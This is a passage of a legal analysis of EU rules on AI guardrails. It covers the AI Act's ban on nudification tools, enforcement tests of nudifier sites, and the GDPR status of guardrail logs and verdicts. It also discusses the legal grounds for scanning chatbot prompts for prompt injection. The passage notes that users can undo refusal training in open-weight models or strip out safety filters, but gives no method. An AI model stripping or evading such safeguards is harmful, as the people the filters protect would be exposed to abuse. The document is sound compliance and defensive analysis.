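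The wording of Article 5(1a) itself is stricter, since it refers to safeguards that "reliably prevent" the outcome. A recital helps to interpret an article but can't override it. Read together, they probably allow a small failure rate if the provider has measured it and fixes the failures it learns about. A provider that installs a well-known filter and never tests it would have trouble demonstrating that the filter works.

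Much of that testing can use artificial faces. Testing whether a system can produce child abuse material is harder, because the attempt may itself be a crime. The "without right" defence depends on national law, so a provider should confirm with the authorities in each country where it tests that the testing is lawful.

### Records for correcting misuse

The duty to correct misuse is hard to meet without records. If a woman reports that a customer used the card-design tool to make a nude picture of her, the bank has to find out why the filters let it through. It needs the time of the request, the versions of the model and filters, the filters' results, and probably the exact prompt. It will also want to repeat the attempt to see whether the result recurs and to check that the fix works. Daily totals would not help, because they don't describe individual requests.

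Storing every photo and prompt would make the investigation easier, but the bank would accumulate its customers' faces, along with any intimate pictures the safeguards failed to block. With child abuse material, keeping a copy could itself be an offence. The bank can often keep the record of how an attack worked separate from the picture it produced. Once the bank has reproduced the attack with an artificial face, it has less reason to keep the victim's image.

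Article 5(1a) refers to "observed or reported" misuse and doesn't expressly require providers to watch every user. This gives providers an incentive not to look for misuse, since they will then observe very little of it. Recital 12 partly addresses this by suggesting that providers who keep control of a system, for instance through a website, could follow and report cases of misuse, in full compliance with EU privacy law. The ban therefore gives the bank a purpose for some monitoring, but the bank still needs a legal basis for it under the GDPR. The AI Act's special provision on bias detection doesn't cover detecting nudification.

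The European Commission may clarify in 2027 how much monitoring is enough. It is consulting until 8 January on draft guidelines for these prohibitions, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Until the Commission adopts a final version, providers have little to rely on beyond Article 5 and recital 12. Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts.

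### Is the standard too vague?

Seck and Maier objected in March 2026, before the final text existed, that the proposals gave too little detail about which measures would suffice. Providers could each interpret "effective" differently. Seck and Maier wanted the law to require detailed explanations of how safeguards work and how effective they are, so that independent technologists could check the claims.

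One reply is that a fixed list of measures would soon be out of date. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued that providers can't guarantee that nobody will get around their safeguards. They wanted providers to review and test their safeguards regularly, and to be liable only if they lacked adequate ones. The final text largely follows this approach, and recital 12 adds the list of measures and the test of adequacy that the earlier proposals lacked.

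The objection still holds for providers who are trying to comply. Neither Article 5 nor recital 12 gives an acceptable failure rate, and Article 5(1a) doesn't require anyone to publish test results. Two companies could measure the same 1% failure rate and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is low enough. The vagueness matters much less for sites that offer to undress anyone and only ask users to tick a box.

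### Open-weight models

Open-weight models have trained parameters that anyone can download and run. After the download, the developer can't check or log prompts, suspend an abusive account or force users to install a fix. The developer can still clean the training data and add refusal training before release, but a later user may be able to undo the refusal training.

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann want responsibility to fall on whoever removes the protections and builds a new system, rather than on the original developer. Recital 12 partly supports this position. It provides for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider releases the system, and mentions open-source releases as an example. But it does not exempt open-source releases, and the AI Act's general exception for open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices.

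Much will depend on what counts as "significant technical modification". Retraining a model on thousands of explicit images probably qualifies, but deleting one line of code that calls a safety filter probably doesn't, although it can have the same effect. It is also unclear when a bare model becomes an "AI system", since the AI Act treats a model as a component that needs further parts, such as an interface. A company that puts open weights behind a website clearly provides a system, and it can add the runtime filters and records that the original developer can't.

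### Enforcement

On the first day of the ban, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported tests of the ten most-visited nudification websites, which Mantzarlis ran with Benjamin Shultz. Nine were accessible in Germany and Italy. None of the ten rejected the test photo because of its content, eight started generating a nude version without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. At least two sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October.

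Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) quotes Shultz as saying the ban was "still functioning as a recommendation, rather than a prohibition". A test on the first morning is weak evidence of how well authorities will enforce the ban over a year, but it does show that fear of fines hadn't made the sites withdraw in advance.

The test also showed why a violation may be hard to prove. The ban protects identifiable people, but the researchers used an AI-generated photo to avoid undressing a real person. A site's operator could therefore claim that the site would have refused a real photo. That is hard to believe of a site whose only safeguard is a checkbox, but an authority needs evidence to impose a fine. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full visibility into how the sites process uploads, or a protected way to test them with real images that people have donated for such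 tests. Donated images seem better for privacy, because inspectors wouldn't have to open photos of victims without their knowledge.

*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that national market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement. The delays in national supervision that helped postpone the high-risk rules may also hold back this ban, and operators outside the EU can be hard to identify or make pay. The European Commission has also put pressure on the companies that help users find the apps. Stanciuc reports that on 2 December it sent information requests under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta.

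The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two, as Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). A bank with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €70 million over its card-design tool, while a nudification start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined up to €140,000. An order to withdraw the service, or the loss of its hosting and search traffic, may be a more serious threat to the start-up.

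## Which guardrail data are personal data, and who is responsible for them

The GDPR restricts a guardrail's records only where they contain personal data. Almost all of the bank's records do, because customers log in and the bank can connect each message to an account. Other companies receive parts of the same records, and those parts may not be personal data for them.

### The two-part test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) split the definition of personal data into two conditions. The information must relate to a person, and that person must be identified or identifiable. If either condition is not met, the data are anonymous. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

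Information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. The customer's message about her depression relates to her through its content. In one EDPB example, the value of a house relates to the owner through its purpose when someone uses it to set the owner's taxes. In another, a company may collect taxi locations to plan routes, but the locations relate to the drivers through their effect because they also show when each driver takes a break. Similarly, a log of how long flagged messages wait for review could show how fast each of the bank's reviewers works.

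Someone can be identified without a name if they can be distinguished from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. For example, on a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, only one person may be doing both, so that combination can single them out. Data count as anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero.

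### Breyer and the visitor who doesn't log in

The leading case on indirect identification involved security logs. German federal websites recorded visitors' IP addresses, the time, the page requested and any search terms to prevent and prosecute attacks. The addresses changed with each connection, and only a visitor's internet provider could match one to a subscriber.

In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that a dynamic IP address can be personal data for a website even when the internet provider holds the information needed to identify the visitor. The address qualifies if the website has means of identifying the visitor that it is reasonably likely to use. After a cyberattack, the website could apparently ask the authorities to obtain the subscriber's details from the provider. A means doesn't count if the law prohibits it, or if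 it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

The bank might let visitors use its assistant without logging in, and record their IP addresses to trace attackers. It could then hardly argue that the addresses are anonymous, since it keeps them so that someone can identify the people behind them.

### EDPS v SRB and the separately kept key

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on a decision about compensation. Participants first registered with proof of identity. The SRB labelled each comment with a random 33-digit code and sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the register. After five complaints, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have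 told participants that Deloitte would receive their comments.

In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the CJEU held that personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who express them. A complaint about card fees therefore relates to the customer who typed it, even if it contains nothing else about her. The comments in the case also remained personal data for the Single Resolution Board, because it held the key that linked codes to names.

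For Deloitte, the same comments might not be personal data, but only if it could not undo the separation while it worked on them and could not identify who wrote them in other ways, such as cross-checking with other data. The Court did not need to decide whether Deloitte met these conditions. The duty to inform people about recipients depends on what the controller can identify when it collects the data, so the SRB had to mention Deloitte either way. The bank must likewise tell customers who receives their data, or at least what kinds of companies do, even if those companies see only codes.

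These judgments should remain relevant if the GDPR is reformed. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add wording on pseudonymisation.

### Each item the guardrail handles

The table takes the bank's point of view:

| Item | When it is personal data | When it may not be |
| --- | --- | --- |
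| Prompt | When a customer typed it, or it describes an identifiable person | A test attack about invented people |
| Output | When the bank can link it to a customer, or it mentions someone identifiable | A standard answer stored without any link to a conversation |
| Retrieved document | A payslip, an account statement, or a record that a customer's question led to the page on debt advice | The public price list on its own |
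| Verdict | When the bank can link it to an account or conversation | A verdict on a test attack |
| Score | As for the verdict | As for the verdict |
| Embedding | When the bank can link it to a customer, or recover from it what an identifiable person wrote | The embedding of a test attack |
| Hashed identifier | When the bank can match it to a customer, or use it to single one out | Only if nobody relevant can do either |
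| Aggregate count | When the group is very small, or someone can combine totals to isolate one person | A total for a large group |

Personal data include assessments, such as a filter's verdict or a score, which expresses the same assessment more precisely. In the SRB judgment, the CJEU recalled an earlier case in which an examiner's comments on an exam paper related to both the candidate and the examiner. When one of the bank's reviewers overrules the filter and adds a note, the entry is therefore personal data about both the customer and the reviewer.

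An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), a report written for the EDPB, explains that words with related meanings, such as "king" and "queen", end up close together. A guardrail can therefore store the embeddings of past attacks and check whether a new message is similar. Under the draft guidelines, information can relate to a person even if it takes further processing to reveal the link, and software can sometimes reconstruct much of a short text from its embedding. It is safest to assume that an embedding has the same status as the prompt it came from, unless tests show that nobody could recover anything about an identifiable person.

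Hashing turns an identifier into a string that looks random, but the same identifier always produces the same string. If the bank's customer numbers have eight digits, there are only 100 million possibilities, and an ordinary computer can quickly hash them all and look for a match. The EDPB lists easily reversed pseudonyms among the simple cases of data that are not anonymous. Adding a secret key to the hash stops outsiders from finding a match this way, but the bank still can because it has the key.

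Subtracting one total from another can reveal information about an individual. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total, while an internal report shows that it has six engineers and that five of them together earn €480,000. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. At the bank, one report might show 12 self-harm flags for a region, and another might show 11 for the same region without its smallest branch. If only one of that branch's customers used the assistant that day, staff who know which customer it was can tell who triggered the flag.

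### Testing whether a log is anonymous

The draft guidelines offer three criteria for data that a controller believes to be anonymous. Data that pass all of them are safe to treat as anonymous, and a failure calls for further analysis. Consider a log entry with no account number that reads "14:02, self-harm, low, allowed, card freeze":

- No Record Isolation: no combination of values may be unique to one person. This entry probably fails, because few customers freeze a card in any given minute.
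- No Linkage: nobody may be able to match the record to other data about the same person. The bank's card system also recorded a freeze at 14:02, along with the customer's name.
- No Inference: nobody may be able to deduce something specific and meaningful about an individual from the data. Here, an employee could deduce that the named customer had written something that troubled the filter.

To apply these criteria, a controller can ask whether anyone at all could identify the person, which is simpler and more cautious, or examine what each relevant party could realistically do. The second method follows the legal standard more closely, but the controller can reach the wrong answer if it overlooks a party's resources. For this entry, both methods give the same answer for the bank because it holds the card records itself.

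### Flags that suggest illness or crime

A verdict can be more sensitive than the message behind it, because it reduces a long conversation to one searchable label. The CJEU's *AR v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2026) concerned the online publication of a person's name and sporting ban after a doping offence. According to a CJEU press release (2026), data concern health if they can reveal someone's past, present or future physical or mental health, even indirectly and by deduction.

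By that standard, a self-harm verdict next to an account number is probably health data. The filter classifies texts rather than people, but an employee who sees three "self-harm, high" entries for one account will draw a conclusion about the customer, even if the customer was only asking how to donate to a suicide prevention charity.

The EDPB also cites an earlier CJEU ruling involving Meta. Under that ruling, if a dataset mixes special category data with other data and the two cannot be processed separately, the whole dataset counts as special category data. The bank therefore has good reason to keep self-harm verdicts in their own table, so that staff can work with the other verdicts without accessing the self-harm ones.

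Fraud flags may fall under Article 10 of the GDPR, which allows organisations to process data on criminal convictions and offences only under official control or where a law authorises it. The CJEU held that the doping offences in the case before it fall outside Article 10 because anti-doping rules apply only to athletes, much as disciplinary rules apply only to the members of a group. Fraud is a crime whoever commits it, so that reasoning doesn't exclude a "suspected fraud" verdict on a loan applicant. The verdict is only a classifier's suspicion, however, and it is unclear how strong a suspicion has to be for Article 10 to apply.

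A verdict that a customer broke the assistant's terms of use is closer to a disciplinary matter. "Prompt injection" could belong in either category, since some people try it out of idle curiosity and others to get into a stranger's account. The bank can reduce the problem by choosing labels that describe the text or the next step, such as "instruction in uploaded file" or "needs manual check". Such labels help little if everyone at the bank understands "needs manual check" to mean fraud.

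### When a vendor holds only tokens

Suppose the bank gives a security research company a month of verdicts, with a random token in place of each account number and only the date of each check. The company studies attack patterns for its own publications and has no access to the bank's key. The file remains personal data for the bank but may well be anonymous for the company, because whether data are personal for an independent recipient depends on that recipient's own means of identifying people. The EDPB applies the same approach to a hospital that sends patient records without identifying details to an independent research institute.

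The argument usually fails once the bank adds the prompts. Customers type names, addresses and account numbers, and even without these, a combination of other details can identify them. For example, someone who knows the customer may recognise a woman on sick leave with depression who has a joint account and a former husband who still has a card. The comments in the SRB case were also free text, but they answered seven set questions about a bank's resolution in limited space, whereas people tell a chatbot much more about themselves.

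If one prompt in a thousand identified someone, the bank would send the company 50 such prompts a day. Under the draft guidelines, even that small share would require the company to treat the whole dataset as containing personal data, unless it handled the identifying parts separately. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make it cheaper and faster to find and combine the information needed for re-identification.

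A token can be personal data even when no free text accompanies it. In another of the EDPB's examples, an advertising company receives only pseudonyms but uses them to follow people across websites and choose their adverts. The company is identifying those people, because it distinguishes them and treats them differently. A guardrail vendor does much the same when it counts failed attacks per token and slows down the worst offenders. Linking attempts over time helps the vendor catch persistent attackers, but it also makes the token personal data.

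A contract clause that forbids the vendor to identify anyone is useful, but the EDPB doesn't treat it as equivalent to a legal prohibition, because the parties can change or ignore the clause. If the vendor is likely to pass the file to a customer that could match it with other records, the data become personal for that transfer, and indirectly for the vendor too.

A more basic obstacle for most guardrail vendors is that they work on the bank's behalf. According to the draft guidelines, a processor has to look at the data from the controller's perspective, so a log that is personal data for the bank is personal data for its processor, even if the processor sees only tokens. The EDPB reasons that the GDPR is meant to stop controllers from escaping their duties by outsourcing. A vendor might reply that Deloitte was working under a contract with the SRB, and the CJEU still considered what Deloitte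 itself could identify. The CJEU didn't discuss how the answer would change for a processor, so the point remains open. Until a court settles it, a vendor that follows the bank's instructions should plan on being subject to the GDPR.

### Who is controller and who is processor

These GDPR roles don't correspond to the AI Act's roles. The company that developed the model is a "provider" under the AI Act, but under the GDPR it may be a processor, a controller, or both, for different uses of the same prompt.

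The bank is the controller for the assistant and its guardrail because it chose to scan messages and decides which categories to look for and what to log. It therefore has to find a legal basis, inform customers and answer their requests. It can't avoid these duties by arranging to see only weekly totals while the vendor keeps the details, because the CJEU has held that a party can be a joint controller of data it has no access to.

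The guardrail vendor is a processor as long as it scans messages only on the bank's instructions. Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract that limits the vendor to documented instructions and covers confidentiality, security, subcontractors, audits, help with customers' requests, and the deletion or return of data when the service ends. The vendor must also report data breaches to the bank. The software has to support many of these terms. The bank needs its own settings for what the vendor logs and when it deletes the logs, a store separate from those of other clients, and a way to find one customer's entries.

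If the vendor itself decides to use the bank's messages to improve the filter it sells to everyone, it becomes the controller for that use and needs its own legal ground. The bank also needs a justification for giving the vendor the data. The contract should therefore specify whether the vendor may train on customer messages, and the software should keep such training switched off unless the bank has agreed to it. The vendor can often improve the filter with verdicts on invented attacks instead, which doesn't raise these legal issues.

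The model provider is the hardest to classify because it can be both a processor and a controller. It is a processor when it turns a prompt into a reply for the bank. It is a controller when it also scans prompts for misuse of its models, such as attempts to get help with weapons, and decides for itself what to look for, who reviews the hits and how long to keep them. It may have good reasons for this monitoring, including the AI Act's duties on models with systemic risk, but the purpose is still its own rather than the bank's.

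One contract can cover both roles if it separates them by purpose. For abuse monitoring, it should state what triggers a human review, how long the provider keeps flagged prompts, which other uses are prohibited, and who informs customers and answers their questions. If the two companies decide together what the monitoring is for and how it works, they are joint controllers, and Article 26 of the GDPR requires them to agree on who fulfils which duties.

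The bank can reduce what the model provider learns by sending a new token for each conversation instead of a customer number, and by leaving the customer's name out of the standing instructions. The provider then can't easily use the token to link one customer's conversations. But it can still read about the depression and the former husband, so the bank should assume that the provider's abuse logs contain personal data, including health data.

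## Legal grounds for scanning prompts

The bank is the controller for its guardrail, so it needs a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR before it starts scanning messages. Consent works poorly for security because attackers can refuse it. The customer's contract with the bank is little better, since the filter also processes data about people who have no such contract. That leaves legitimate interest and, for some tasks, a legal obligation.

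### The three-step test, applied to attacks

The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* on legitimate interest, which became final on 10 November 2026, set three conditions that a controller must meet. The controller should assess and document all three before it starts processing data.

First, the interest must be lawful, clearly articulated and real at the time of processing. "Stopping injected instructions from freezing cards or revealing balances" is clear enough, while "making AI safe" is too vague, and the threat of injected instructions already exists. Recital 49 of the GDPR also recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest where processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. It mentions public authorities, emergency response teams, network operators and security companies, but not banks. The CJEU nevertheless applied the recital to a social network in its 2023 Meta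 judgment, so a bank can probably rely on it too.

Second, the processing must be necessary. It fails if the bank could reasonably achieve the same result just as effectively in a less intrusive way. The bank can't tell which messages contain an attack without checking them, so reading each message once in memory is probably necessary. Keeping the text for a year is a separate operation and needs its own justification.

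Third, the customers' interests must not override the bank's. The EDPB looks at the effect on people, what they can reasonably expect, and any extra safeguards. Customers presumably expect a bank to check for fraud, but few would expect an employee to read about their depression. The law firm A&O Shearman reports in *The European Data Protection Board publishes draft guidelines on legitimate interest* that the EDPB warned in its 2024 draft that some security tools analyse the content of communications on a large scale, which can weigh heavily in this assessment. The bank's filter, which scans 50,000 messages a day, is such a tool. The bank's case is strongest if software scans the messages, the categories are narrow and few employees see the text.

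The *Breyer* case, which settled when IP addresses are personal data, also dealt with keeping security logs. German law let website operators keep visitors' data after a visit only for billing. The CJEU found this too strict because it left no room to weigh operators' interests against visitors'. It accepted that the federal bodies running the websites might have a legitimate interest in keeping them operational, but it did not approve the logs. Back in Germany, the Federal Court of Justice asked in 2017 for findings on how serious the threat of attacks was. It noted that the government kept no IP logs on many of its sites because they faced little "attack pressure".

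The bank should therefore keep figures on the attacks it faces. An assistant that can freeze cards probably attracts more attacks than one that only explains fees, which can justify fuller logs. But *Breyer* concerned IP addresses, page names and search terms, which usually reveal much less than a conversation with a chatbot, so the case is better support for keeping verdicts and account numbers than for keeping prompts.

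### Each purpose needs its own justification

Recital 49 of the GDPR covers attacks on the system. A customer who asks for a racist joke isn't attacking the system, so the bank needs a different legitimate interest for blocking that request, even if the same classifier handles both attacks and offensive requests.

| Purpose | What the bank uses | Best argument for it | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
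| Blocking attacks | Every message, once, in memory | Attacks can harm account holders | Storing the text needs a further reason |
| Policing content | Every message and reply | A harmful reply can hurt the customer and the bank | Nobody else sees a private chat |
| Improving the filter | Some flagged and wrongly flagged messages | Attackers adapt, so an old filter gets worse | Invented messages may be enough |
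| Training a general model | As many conversations as possible | A better product | Customers wrote to get help with their accounts |

According to the National Law Review, the 2024 draft also called on controllers to specify the type of fraud they want to prevent and the data they need for it. A bank that writes only "fraud" in its assessment hasn't explained why the filter should scan questions about mortgages.

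If the bank collected messages to stop attacks and later wants to use them for something else, the new purpose must be compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists what to consider, including the link between the purposes, the context, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for people and the safeguards.

A 2022 CJEU case shows how this could apply to improving the filter. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied customer data into a test database after a technical fault, to run tests and correct errors. It then forgot to delete the copy, and an ethical hacker accessed it. The Court held that testing and fixing errors could be compatible with the original purpose, because customers rely on a working service, but that Digi could not keep the copy after finishing the tests.

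By the same reasoning, the bank could probably use a few hundred wrongly blocked messages to correct its filter, provided it deletes them afterwards. Training a general model is much harder to link to the original purpose, and there is almost no link if the bank trains the model for a product it sells to others.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover scraped training data, but many of the measures they suggest would also work for prompts. They suggest that before collecting anything, a developer should consider synthetic data, set precise criteria and filter out categories of data it doesn't need. Afterwards, it can replace real data with synthetic data or pseudonymise what remains. The bank can inform people and offer an opt-out more easily than a web scraper can, because it knows its customers. However, those customers don't expect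 strangers to read their messages, whereas people who post on a public website do.

### When a legal obligation can be the ground

A legal obligation gives the bank more certainty than a legitimate interest, partly because customers have no right to object to processing based on a legal obligation. The EDPB (2025) explained in draft guidelines on online platforms that the obligation must be clear, precise and foreseeable. The law must also indicate when and under what conditions controllers may process the data, and there must be no equally effective but less intrusive alternative.

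A bank could base prompt scanning on several legal obligations. The most useful is probably in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on IT risk in finance that has applied since January 2025. Article 10 requires financial firms to detect anomalous activity and monitor what users do, which is a good basis for counting failed tool calls or detecting 200 messages in a minute from one account. It is a weaker basis for a classifier that reads messages for meaning, because it doesn't mention their wording.

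Article 15 of the AI Act, which will apply to the credit variant, requires resilience against attacks but lets the provider choose the method. Such an open-ended duty can still be a legal obligation. One of the EDPB's examples is the EU's copyright directive, which requires certain sharing platforms to make "best efforts" to keep protected works off their services. But that duty concerns specific works that rightsholders have reported. Article 15 does not depend on any similar report, and interpreting it as a requirement to scan every prompt seems too broad.

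Article 15 can still help the bank within the legitimate interest test. Wünschelbaum argues in *Without Prejudice to What?* that other EU laws shape what counts as a legitimate interest and what people can reasonably expect. On that view, a customer who applies for credit through an AI system should expect the provider to defend the system, because the law requires it. The ban on systems that can generate intimate images probably strengthens a provider's interest in the same way.

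Some obligations arise only after the bank notices something suspicious. Anti-money-laundering law requires banks to report suspicious transactions, so an employee who finds evidence of one while reviewing a blocked message may have to report it. That duty justifies making the report, but not reading everyone's messages to look for more evidence.

### How far the guidelines for platforms apply to a chatbot

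The most detailed official guidance on voluntary scanning concerns companies that carry or store other people's content. The Digital Services Act (DSA) prevents governments from requiring these companies to monitor everything. Under Article 7, they don't lose their protection from liability just because they voluntarily search for illegal content.

In its 2025 draft, the EDPB called legitimate interest the most suitable legal ground for voluntary searches for illegal content, because no law requires them. It also urged companies to avoid using personal data as far as possible. The final version, *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), followed on 17 September 2026. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB explains that it changed the advice on personal data to acknowledge that detecting illegal content often requires such data. It also added a paragraph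 on the legal ground.

Most of the draft's reasoning applies equally to a chatbot. Like a platform, the bank scans without a direct legal order, and even a low error rate produces many mistakes at its volume. It should also tell people which interest it pursues and what it does to their messages. It will probably need a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to people, because the EDPB treats scoring and systematic monitoring as signs that one is necessary.

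The bank has a weaker interest to weigh against its customers' rights than a platform does. The EDPB considers detecting illegal content legitimate especially when the content could reach the public through a platform, but a message to the bank's assistant reaches no other customer. Blocking a hateful prompt therefore mostly protects the bank from an embarrassing reply. The bank may still do this, but it would struggle to justify keeping a history of each customer's offensive remarks.

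The bank's assistant probably isn't covered by the DSA's rules for platforms, because customers use it to talk to the bank, not to publish. Larger chatbots come closer to being covered. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT is a very large online search engine, with extra duties to follow by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, link this status to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. They leave open whether the Commission will designate the chat function separately.

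Neither kind of company can scan messages simply to help the police. In the Meta judgment, the CJEU held that sharing information with law enforcement to prevent and prosecute crime is, in principle, not a legitimate interest of a private company when that aim is unrelated to its business. A company can process data for that purpose if a legal obligation requires it. The bank can therefore look for fraud against its own customers, but not for signs that those customers shoplift.

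### Child abuse material and the ePrivacy exception

The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of electronic communications, so it restricts scanning even where the GDPR might allow it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) makes an exception until 3 April 2028 for messaging providers that voluntarily look for child sexual abuse material or the solicitation of children. The previous exception expired on 3 April 2026 because the legislators failed to agree in time.

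The exception covers only "number-independent interpersonal communications services", such as webmail and messaging apps. EU telecoms law defines an interpersonal service as one that lets a limited number of people exchange information with recipients they choose. The regulation doesn't mention chatbots, but an ordinary chatbot doesn't fit this definition because the customer is writing to a machine.

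It seems that neither the ePrivacy confidentiality rule nor the exception applies to the bank's assistant, and that the bank needs only a ground under the GDPR. The confidentiality rule mainly protects messages from those who carry them or listen in, whereas the bank is the recipient of the customer's message. One argument for applying the rule is that a recital of the telecoms law includes communications with companies where people take part on at least one side, and the customer is a person.

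If the assistant works inside a messaging app or joins a group chat between people, however, the company that runs the messaging service needs the exception to scan their messages. Getting this classification wrong could be serious because, as Wünschelbaum explains, the CJEU has held that the GDPR's legal grounds are unavailable where the ePrivacy rules govern the processing.

A language model might also have trouble meeting the exception's conditions. Tools that scan text must be unable to deduce the substance of a conversation and may only detect patterns that point to abuse, but modern guardrail classifiers are useful because they respond to meaning. Other conditions would also be sensible for a chatbot. An employee must confirm newly discovered material before the provider reports it, and the provider must delete the data within 12 months.

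### Health data in free text

Scanning a prompt in which a customer mentions her depression requires more than a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR. Article 9 also prohibits processing special category data, which includes health data, unless an exception applies, and there is no exception for legitimate interests or security.

The existing exceptions don't suit guardrails well. The bank could ask for explicit consent before the chat begins, as long as customers who refuse can get the same help by phone. But a customer can't consent for another person whose illness she mentions. The exception for legal claims helps if the bank has to keep a particular message for a dispute, but it doesn't cover routine scanning. The exception for substantial public interest requires a basis in EU or national law. The exception for saving lives applies only if the person is physically or legally unable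 to consent, and someone who is typing can usually consent.

Taken literally, Article 9 would prohibit a filter from reading many ordinary messages and the assistant from answering them. An email server would face much the same problem. During the EDPB's consultation, one participant complained that applying Article 9 to incidental data could make it harder to protect users.

The CJEU's case law is mixed. In a 2019 case about Google, the Court applied the prohibition on processing sensitive data to search engines only within their responsibilities, powers and capabilities, which in practice meant after someone asked them to remove a link. This suggests that a company need not inspect everything in advance for sensitive data. In the Meta judgment, however, the Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the company is trying to obtain sensitive information.

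The bank can reasonably argue that a filter's contact with health data is incidental if the filter looks for injected instructions, ignores illness and discards the text. It can't argue this for a self-harm category, because the purpose of that category is to notice signs of distress. If the bank wants that category, explicit consent is the safest ground. It can also have the assistant show a helpline number without recording a verdict against the account. This is still processing under the GDPR, but it limits the consequences because there is no record for an employee to find later.

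### Suspected offences and people who never wrote

If a "suspected fraud" verdict falls under Article 10 of the GDPR, which covers data about offences, the bank needs a law that authorises the processing with suitable safeguards, as well as passing the legitimate interest test. Such laws differ from country to country. The Dutch law that supplements the GDPR, for example, lets an organisation process such data to protect itself against offences that someone has committed, or is likely to commit, against it or its staff. A bank that operates in ten countries may need to find an authorising law in each, or use a neutral label that doesn't accuse anybody of a crime.

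Legitimate interest can also cover data about the woman's former husband, which is one reason it suits guardrails better than consent. But he has no say in what she writes and no reason to expect the bank's filter to scan it, so the bank needs to weigh his interests separately in the balancing test.

The GDPR generally requires a controller to inform people when it gets their data from someone else, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Writing to everyone customers mention would be unreasonable, and a letter to a customer's former husband would reveal that she had written about him. A public notice explaining how the assistant handles such information seems better. The bank can also avoid making his name searchable in the logs, because a guardrail doesn't need a list of the people customers complain about.

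### Article 4a and a filter that blocks some groups more often

The AI Act contains one exception for sensitive data that guardrail developers can use, but only to find and correct bias. The Omnibus moved it from Article 10(5), which covered providers of high-risk systems, to a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers and other AI systems. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), on the Omnibus proposal, treats the exception as a case of substantial public interest under Article 9 of the GDPR. The rest of the GDPR still applies, so anyone relying on the exception also needs a legal basis under Article 6.

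The conditions carried over from Article 10(5) are demanding. An organisation may use special category data only if it cannot effectively detect and correct bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must restrict access and reuse, apply strong security measures such as pseudonymisation, and prevent other parties from accessing the data. It must also document why it needed the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

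Suppose the bank suspects that its filter blocks Muslim customers more often than others. It can first test the filter with 1,000 invented banking questions in two versions, one mentioning a donation to a mosque and the other a donation to a sports club. If the filter blocks 12 of the mosque questions and only 4 of the others, the bank has good reason to investigate, and it hasn't used anyone's personal data. As long as tests like this work, Article 4a doesn't permit the use of real sensitive data.

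Invented questions may miss subtler differences, such as the way members of an ethnic minority write. To measure those, the bank would need real messages from people whose ethnic origin it knows, but it normally has no record of this. Guessing origin from surnames would create new sensitive data, much of it wrong. A better option may be to ask 300 volunteers for explicit consent and ten messages each. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of messages in general would block about 30 of these 3,000 if it treated the volunteers no differently. The test would easily detect a rate three times as high, but not one only a tenth higher.

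For systems that are not high-risk, the EDPB and EDPS wanted to limit the exception to bias that could cause sufficiently serious harm. They also wanted to keep the requirement of strict necessity, which the Commission's proposal had weakened. A bank that follows both recommendations would probably comply with Article 4a even on a strict reading. Under the recommendations, wrongly blocking a question about opening hours would hardly justify processing data on religion, but repeatedly blocking requests to freeze stolen cards might. Processing is easier to justify in the credit variant because a blocked message could prevent someone from getting a loan.

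The bank doesn't need Article 4a to compare men with women or younger customers with older ones, because sex and age are not special category data. It also cannot use Article 4a to keep self-harm verdicts for security.

### The pending changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a second omnibus law that would amend the GDPR. It would narrow the definition of personal data and confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. It would also add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in an AI system or its training data despite the controller's efforts to keep them out. The controller would have to remove any such data it found or, if that took disproportionate effort, prevent the system from revealing them.

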